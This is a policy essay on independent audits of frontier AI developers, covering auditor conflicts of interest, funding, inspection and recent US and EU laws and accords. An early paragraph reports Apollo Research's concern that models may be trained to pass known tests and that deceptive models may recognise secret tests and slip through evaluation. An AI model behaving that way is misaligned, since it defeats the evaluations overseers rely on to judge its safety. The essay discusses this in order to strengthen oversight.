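An auditor with no conflict of interest can still give people false confidence. Apollo Research's *Theories of Change for AI Auditing*, an early statement of the company's aims, lists several ways this could happen. The auditor may misjudge how much assurance its tests provide. A developer may use an audit to cover for poor safety practices, do less safety work of its own because it expects the auditor to catch problems, or point to the audit to avoid liability after an accident.

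Tests can lose their value once developers know what an auditor measures, because they may train their models, directly or indirectly, to pass. Apollo also describes a selection effect that can occur without such training. If developers release only models that pass every test, the released models will include the safe ones and any that are especially good at deceiving testers. Keeping some tests secret helps with the training problem but only partly with the selection effect, since a deceptive model might also recognise a secret test.

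Apollo also warned that auditors with only a few major customers have an incentive to become "sycophantic", and that developers who choose their own auditors will drive down cost and therefore safety. It thought regulators should choose the auditors and have the power to act on their findings. Developers still choose Apollo and can ignore its advice.

### Disclosure and access

METR, SecureBio, Transluce, RAND and four other organisations founded the AI Evaluator Forum in December 2025. The forum's standard, AEF-1, deals mainly with disclosure. According to Brundage and colleagues, under the standard payment should not depend on the result, and evaluators have to disclose conflicts of interest, including financial dependence. Evaluators can also base their contracts on AEF-1, so a developer that wants worse terms has to explain why.

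SecureBio says that it follows the AEF-1 standard and that developers may not redact its results to conceal unfavourable findings. This principle is of limited use when a developer can block the whole report, as Anthropic can with SecureBio's current review. Disclosing a conflict of interest lets readers discount the evaluator's conclusions but does not remove the conflict. Evaluators also answer AEF-1's questions about themselves.

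Brundage and colleagues propose a stronger response to restricted access, which they take from financial auditing. If a company refuses access without good reason, the auditor should draw an adverse inference, meaning that it counts the refusal against the company. Today, a gap in the evidence often leads only to a note about limitations. Someone independent would have to settle disputes over whether a reason was good enough.

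### Pooled money and assigned auditors

If auditors were paid from a common fund, their income would not depend on the approval of any one client. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that frontier companies pay into an AI Assessment Fund, with the Frontier Model Forum convening the first contributors. The fund could start quickly this way, but the Forum represents the companies, so an independent body should decide who receives the money. If contributions are voluntary, companies could also threaten to withdraw.

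A compulsory levy would avoid that threat, and fees on public companies and brokers already finance the PCAOB in this way. The rate could be low, since a levy of 0.1 per cent on a developer with $10 billion in annual revenue would raise $10 million a year, more than the estimated cost of an audit at either of the two highest AI Assurance Levels. Brundage and colleagues also suggest that insurers could pay, because an insurer that underestimates a risk loses money. This would work only if the insurer had to cover the losses, which is doubtful for a catastrophe large enough to bankrupt it. Brundage and colleagues do not recommend any one model because there is little evidence about how well the alternatives work.

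Some of the best evidence comes from an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, published in 2013 by Esther Duflo and three other economists. Factories there normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. The researchers randomly assigned auditors to one group of factories, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and had other people repeat some of the measurements. In the second year they also paid auditors for accuracy. These auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a reading met the legal limit, and their factories reduced their pollution.

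The experiment changed several things at once, so it cannot show that assigning auditors would work without the repeated measurements. Checking a smokestack is also much easier than checking a judgement about whether a model would deceive its developer. Still, the experiment shows that changing who chooses, pays and checks an auditor can greatly affect the same kind of work.

Scholl thinks random assignment would destroy the competition that is supposed to make verifiers innovate. This is true if every licensed auditor gets the same share of the work. An assigning body could instead give more work to auditors whose findings had been replicated. Auditors would then compete for the assigning body's approval rather than the developer's. Frontier AI has so few qualified auditors that assignment would initially mean choosing among two or three teams for each subject.

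### Cooling-off periods and rotation

Brundage and colleagues recommend waiting periods for people who move between auditors and developers. A long wait could exclude many of the few people who understand frontier models. They therefore suggest that a recent employee of a developer could do a narrow technical task as a subcontractor but not lead the audit. Lead auditors should own no shares in the company they audit. Former employees may struggle to comply quickly, because shares in a private company are difficult to sell.

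*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) recommends rotating evaluators to reduce familiarity and the risk that they adopt the company's point of view. This risk is greatest for evaluators who share an office with the people they assess. But a new team has to learn the company's systems from scratch, which is a serious loss of time when an evaluation lasts only four months. Replacing a few evaluators at a time would preserve some of that knowledge.

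### Inspecting the auditors

Waiting periods and disclosure cannot show whether an auditor did careful work. Brundage and colleagues want a nonprofit version of the PCAOB for AI, which would examine audits, withdraw accreditation from poor auditors, and set standards subject to final government approval. Its inspectors would work from the auditor's records, so they could ask why the auditor accepted a developer's explanation, or whether anyone read the transcripts behind a low score, without waiting for an accident.

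The original PCAOB shows both the value of inspection and its limits. In about 46 per cent of the audits it inspected in 2023, its staff thought the auditor had not gathered enough evidence to support the audit opinion. The board picks many risky audits, so the figure does not represent all audits, but it is high for a profession that had been inspected for two decades.

Inspectors need protection from the same pressures as auditors. KPMG, one of the four largest accounting firms, hired people from the PCAOB and used their contacts there to obtain confidential lists of the audits the board planned to inspect. In 2019 it paid a $50 million penalty, partly for using this information to alter its records. An AI inspectorate would be more exposed to these pressures because it would recruit from the same few hundred specialists as the evaluators and developers. It would also need a legal right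 to see auditors' files, including developers' confidential material, which AI evaluators cannot now share without the developer's consent.

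## Laws and agreements that call for outside audits

In 2026, Illinois passed the first American law requiring frontier developers to let an outside auditor check their risk management, starting in 2028. Other laws and agreements mention outside evaluation, but their requirements are quite different. A law can require a developer to test its models, follow its own safety framework, or meet a standard set by someone else.

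The developer in the worked audit followed its own rule that no more than 2 per cent of attacks may get past its safeguards. An auditor could not object that this rule was too weak unless the law set a standard for the risk itself.

### Disclosure without audits

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. *California governor signs landmark AI safety law* (Nolan, 2025) describes it as a law on disclosure and whistleblowers. Its main duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must publish a safety framework, comply with it and report serious incidents. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties from January 2027, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

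Neither California nor New York requires independent audits, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine points out in *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). A developer that violates its own framework breaks the law, but the state has to learn of the violation from an incident report, an employee or the press. New York's act has no whistleblower provisions, so employees there have less protection than in California, where, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, employees responsible for safety can sue over retaliation themselves.

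### Annual audits in Illinois

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) adopted much of the same approach, including the thresholds for computing and revenue, and added an audit. From 1 January 2028, a covered developer must publish and follow a framework for catastrophic risk. The Act defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident involving weapons of mass destruction, autonomous crime or loss of control. The framework must describe the developer's approach to ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, the security of model weights and the company's own use of its models.

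From the same date, or 90 days after it first qualifies if that is later, the developer must also hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor checks compliance with the whole section of the Act on frameworks. That section also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those made reasonably and in good faith. On a plain reading, the auditor would have to consider whether the developer's public claims about risk are true, as well as whether it followed its procedures. Incident reporting is in a different section, so the auditor does not have to check whether the developer told the state about every incident.

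The Act entitles the auditor to all material reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of what the company has published. The company can require the auditor to read this material on its premises and can restrict copying and note-taking. It can pay the auditor, but the payment can't depend on the audit's result, and neither may have a financial interest in the other. The auditor must have experience employing or contracting with people who understand frontier safety.

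The auditor must state in the report whether the developer substantially complied and explain any material deviations. The auditor must also assess the developer's internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible for carrying out the framework have real authority. The lead auditor signs the report. Within 30 days of receiving it, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, which it also sends to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. The developer makes the redactions itself but must describe and justify them. State officials therefore have no automatic right to the full report.

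A developer that skips the audit or breaks its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million the first time and up to $3 million after that. Brundage and colleagues estimated that a moderate-assurance audit would cost $1 million or more, so a first fine might cost a company no more than the audit it skipped. Bad publicity would probably deter a large company more than the fine would.

The Act sets no minimum standard for safeguards. A developer has to describe how it reviews its safeguards before releasing a model, but the developer itself decides whether they are adequate. In the worked audit, an Illinois auditor could report that an engineer's warning had never reached the board, but could not fail the company just because its 2 per cent rule was too lenient.

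### Testing duties in Europe and the United States

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that provide general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to test them, including by deliberately attacking them, and to assess and reduce the risks they pose. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in Illinois. These duties have applied since August 2025. The European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later, with fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

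The Act does not require these companies to hire an auditor. The Commission's AI Office can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can demand access to the model. The law sets the standard for reducing risk, and a public body decides whether a company has met it.

Companies that sign the Code of Practice also commit to having qualified independent evaluators test the model for each systemic risk, in addition to their own testing. A company is exempt if its model is at least as safe as one already assessed, or if it searched early and could not find qualified evaluators. In the second case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. This second exception is sensible given the shortage of evaluators, but it could excuse a company that found none because it offered unattractive terms. The company includes the evaluators'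 reports in its own report on the model to the AI Office. The Code gives the evaluators no role in judging the company's decision to release the model.

The US government has also sought access to models for testing. According to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026), an order signed in June asks for a month of access to advanced models before release, down from 90 days in an earlier draft. That could help the government learn more about what models can do, but it doesn't check how developers manage risk.

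### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, the accord has four layers: the company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment, an internal team checks that this monitoring works, an outside auditor or evaluator checks it independently, and an independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure problems are fixed.

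The outsider assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended", according to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). The company decides what is intended, so a filter designed to stop 98 per cent of attacks would pass if it did so, whatever the remaining 2 per cent could do. The signatories promised to develop common standards, but Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the Accord names no common auditor or single testing method.

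The Accord has no penalties, and its text as quoted includes no deadline and no promise to publish the auditor's findings. Because it allows an evaluator in place of an auditor, a company can probably honour it with narrow projects such as those OpenAI announced in November. The reporting arrangement is better, because an auditor who reports to an independent board committee is harder for managers to ignore. The signatories also accepted that it might eventually make sense to turn these steps into law.

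### The FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, goes furthest. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it on 23 July 2026. According to the legislation tracker BillTrack50, a company's duties under the bill depend on its revenue and spending on AI. Large frontier developers would need an annual independent audit of whether they comply with their own frameworks, much as in Illinois. Very large ones would also need a licensed independent verification organisation to assess, on a continuing basis, whether their frameworks are good enough.

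The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act section by section* (2026) explains that the verifier would judge whether a developer's framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines this as mitigation adequate to ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The company does not set this standard, so a verifier could reject the 2 per cent rule in the worked audit even if the company had followed it.

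But the standard is very loose. Suppose a verifier valued a model's benefits at $50 billion a year and thought the model had a 1 per cent chance each year of causing a $1 trillion disaster. The expected loss would be $10 billion a year, so the model could pass. Under SaferAI's framework, which sets a fixed limit on the probability of each severity of harm, large benefits could not justify such a risk. Two honest verifiers could also value the benefits very differently, and the people who gained from the model might not be those harmed by the disaster.

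The bill's section on disclosure and incident reporting allows penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. A violation lasting a year could cost $365 million, over a hundred times the highest penalty for one violation in Illinois.

*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that in September Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing in November. By 29 November the sponsors were rewriting the bill and had not released the new text. The July version would have barred states from imposing new obligations on developers in several areas, including audits. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that an outline Trahan published on 19 November would let more protective state laws stand. If Congress does not pass the bill before its term ends in early January 2027, the sponsors will have to introduce it again.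 Democrats will then control the House and the committee that handles the bill. Keith (2026), in *Energy and Commerce Committee Faces New Direction After Midterm Elections*, expects Frank Pallone to lead the committee. Democratic control may favour Trahan's version over a ban on state laws.

### How licensing a verifier would work

California has already enacted a much milder system for approving verifiers. Fathom, the nonprofit that campaigns for the idea, sponsored the law, SB 813. In January, the California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026) described a version that included a state commission on AI standards. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the final law on 9 September. Its text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), has no commission and gives the work to the state's Government Operations Agency.

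The agency has until 1 January 2028 to set its criteria, after consulting working groups that must include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. An organisation seeking approval then submits its staff's qualifications and the benchmarks and methods it proposes to use. The agency considers whether the organisation has enough technical expertise, manages its conflicts of interest and is free from control by the companies it assesses. An approved verifier can charge those companies market rates, but its fee can't depend on the result.

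After its first year, the verifier must report annually to the agency and the legislature on its methods, its funding and any changes in its governance. The agency must also write procedures for suspending or removing verifiers, under which it will consider misleading audit reports, poor records, conflicts of interest and lapses in cybersecurity. The law does not provide for anyone to repeat a verifier's work to check it.

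No developer has to hire one of these verifiers, and a good audit would not protect it from being sued. If someone claims that an AI system harmed them, an audit to a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. A court could treat the audit as evidence that the developer took care and still find against the developer. Failing to meet a standard does not by itself make a developer liable.

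Fathom's general plan offers developers more legal protection in exchange for taking part. Stronger protection would bring in more developers, but it would also make a lenient audit more valuable to them. California chose weaker protection, which is safer but may lead few developers to volunteer.

The FRONTIER Act would require each very large developer to retain a verifier licensed by an under secretary in the Commerce Department. The verifier would see unredacted material, and the government could revoke its licence if its work proved poor. The consequences for a developer that received a bad assessment are less clear. Fathom (2026) supports the bill but wants the government to have more ways to make companies close gaps early, "rather than only once a catastrophe is imminent".

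California's second new law, AB 1405, regulates auditors. After 1 January 2029, anyone who sells or conducts audits of the controls a company needs to comply with state law must first join a public register (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). This requirement probably covers a review of whether a developer follows its SB 53 framework, but probably not an ordinary capability test.

To register, an auditor describes its services and methods, pays a fee and receives a number, without any test of its skill. It must then follow certain rules or risk removal from the register. It may not audit its own work, or assign anyone who had material responsibility for the subject at the audited company in the previous 12 months. It must also tell the company what it could not examine and where its access fell short. Earlier versions of the bill barred auditors from joining the company for 12 months after an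 audit, but the final law only stops individuals from seeking or accepting a job there while the audit is under way. Licensed accountants can follow their own profession's standards instead.

### Which instruments set an outside standard

| Instrument | Test the model | Follow the company's own framework | Meet a standard set by others | Maximum penalty | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | As the framework describes | Yes, without an outside audit | No | $1 million per violation | January 2026 |
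| New York RAISE Act | As the framework describes | Yes, without an outside audit | No | $1 million, then $3 million | January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | As the framework describes | Yes, with an annual outside audit | No | $1 million, then $3 million | January 2028 |
| California SB 813 | No | No | Only for verifiers | Loss of approval | Criteria due by January 2028 |
| California AB 1405 | No | No | Only for auditors | Removal from the register; referral for enforcement | January 2029 |
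| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Yes, with outside evaluators for signatories | Yes, for signatories | Yes, but the AI Office judges, not an auditor | 3% of turnover or €15 million | August 2025; fines from August 2026 |
| White House Accord | Yes, by monitoring models | Controls have to work as the company intends | No | None | Signed September 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | As the framework describes | Yes, with an annual outside audit | Yes, for very large developers, with a licensed verifier | $1 million per violation per day | Not law |

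Only the FRONTIER Act, which Congress has not passed, would have an outside auditor judge a developer against a standard the developer did not write. The European duty is already in force, but a public body must judge developers with the staff and experts it can find.

### Should audits be compulsory?

The main argument for compulsory audits is that they give the auditor a right of access. METR softened parts of its *Frontier Risk Report* because it depends on developers' goodwill. An Illinois auditor should have less reason to do this, although the company will still choose its auditor. A legal duty also covers companies that would never volunteer. When audits are voluntary, a developer that invites a thorough one takes on costs and a risk of embarrassment that its competitors can avoid.

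Supporters also compare the proposals with financial audits. According to Citizen Portal, the head of the Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group, told a California committee that businesses would not work without audited accounts. A written framework does little to show that a company is careful if nobody checks it. The law firm Cooley (2026) describes the Illinois Act as a shift from documenting how companies manage risk to demonstrating that their processes work.

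At the same hearing, the California Chamber of Commerce called AB 1405 "premature", arguing that AI auditing has no objective standards for judging an auditor's work. The Chamber expected audits of uneven quality that would cause distrust. This criticism is fairer for adequacy audits than for compliance audits. Standards could also take a very long time to develop if nobody is required to carry out audits, because people would learn how to write standards from doing them.

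Another argument for voluntary arrangements is that they have given auditors much more access than any American law requires. METR's team at Anthropic has company laptops and can talk to staff as colleagues, while the Illinois Act lets a company keep its auditor in a reading room without a notebook. A company might be less open with an outsider whose report could lead to a fine. If every developer did only what the law required, mandatory audits could leave outsiders knowing less about the most cooperative companies, though more about the rest.

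Compulsory compliance audits can also make frameworks worse. A company that faces fines for breaking its own promises has a reason to make vaguer ones, and Google DeepMind had already removed a number from one of its thresholds without the threat of fines. Illinois requires developers to publish a justification within 30 days of a material change but does not require the justification to be sound. An outside standard would largely solve this problem because the company could not weaken it, but it is hard to write one that does not become obsolete. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, supports the FRONTIER Act partly because it licenses verifiers instead of fixing detailed technical rules in law (King).

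Compulsory outside reviews have the support of at least one developer, OpenAI, which endorsed them in September, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. Much of the dispute in Washington is about whether the federal government or the states should make the rules. Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026) describes a panel on 1 December at which Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade group, asked for one national approach. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator from Utah, objected to suspending state laws for three years, calling that period "a lifetime in AI".

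Mandatory audits are best justified as a minimum requirement. The law could require every large developer to accept a compliance audit and guarantee auditors the access they need, while voluntary programmes tested more thorough audits that might later become law.

### Whether the first deadlines are realistic

Illinois lawmakers originally wanted audits to begin in 2027. They amended the bill to move the date to 2028 and clarify the auditors' qualifications, responding to concerns from Anthropic and others, according to Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*. The extra year should be enough for compliance audits if accounting firms lead them and bring in specialists, as Homewood and colleagues suggest.

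Suppose ten developers qualify, and each audit needs five AI specialists for three months. That is 150 months of work, or about 13 people working all year. The field could probably supply them, although those specialists would have less time to test models. If every company wanted its audit in the first three months of 2028, the auditors would need 50 specialists at once, more than METR's entire full-time staff. The Act sets no deadline for the auditor to finish, so companies can spread the work over the year, but they could also delay a bad report.

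Finding auditors without conflicts of interest may be harder than finding enough auditors. The Illinois Act forbids a "financial interest" but does not define the term. The term clearly covers shares but may not cover a large consulting contract or a joint business such as the one between Accenture and Anthropic. California's rule is broader. It covers any business relationship that would reasonably be expected to impair the auditor's independence, but it does not apply until 2029.

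The FRONTIER Act's assessments of adequacy would be much harder to deliver by 2028. The government would first have to write licensing rules and approve verifiers, who would then have to judge very large developers continuously. Even with more staff, verifiers would have no reliable way to calculate the probability of a catastrophe, so a pass would depend heavily on their assumptions.

Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a research organisation, told MLex (2026) that 2027 would be "the year of the AI audit". Much of the preparation has to happen that year. California's criteria for verifiers are due on the day Illinois's audit requirement begins, and Illinois has no approval scheme of its own. Developers will therefore probably choose their first auditors before any state has officially judged whether they are competent.
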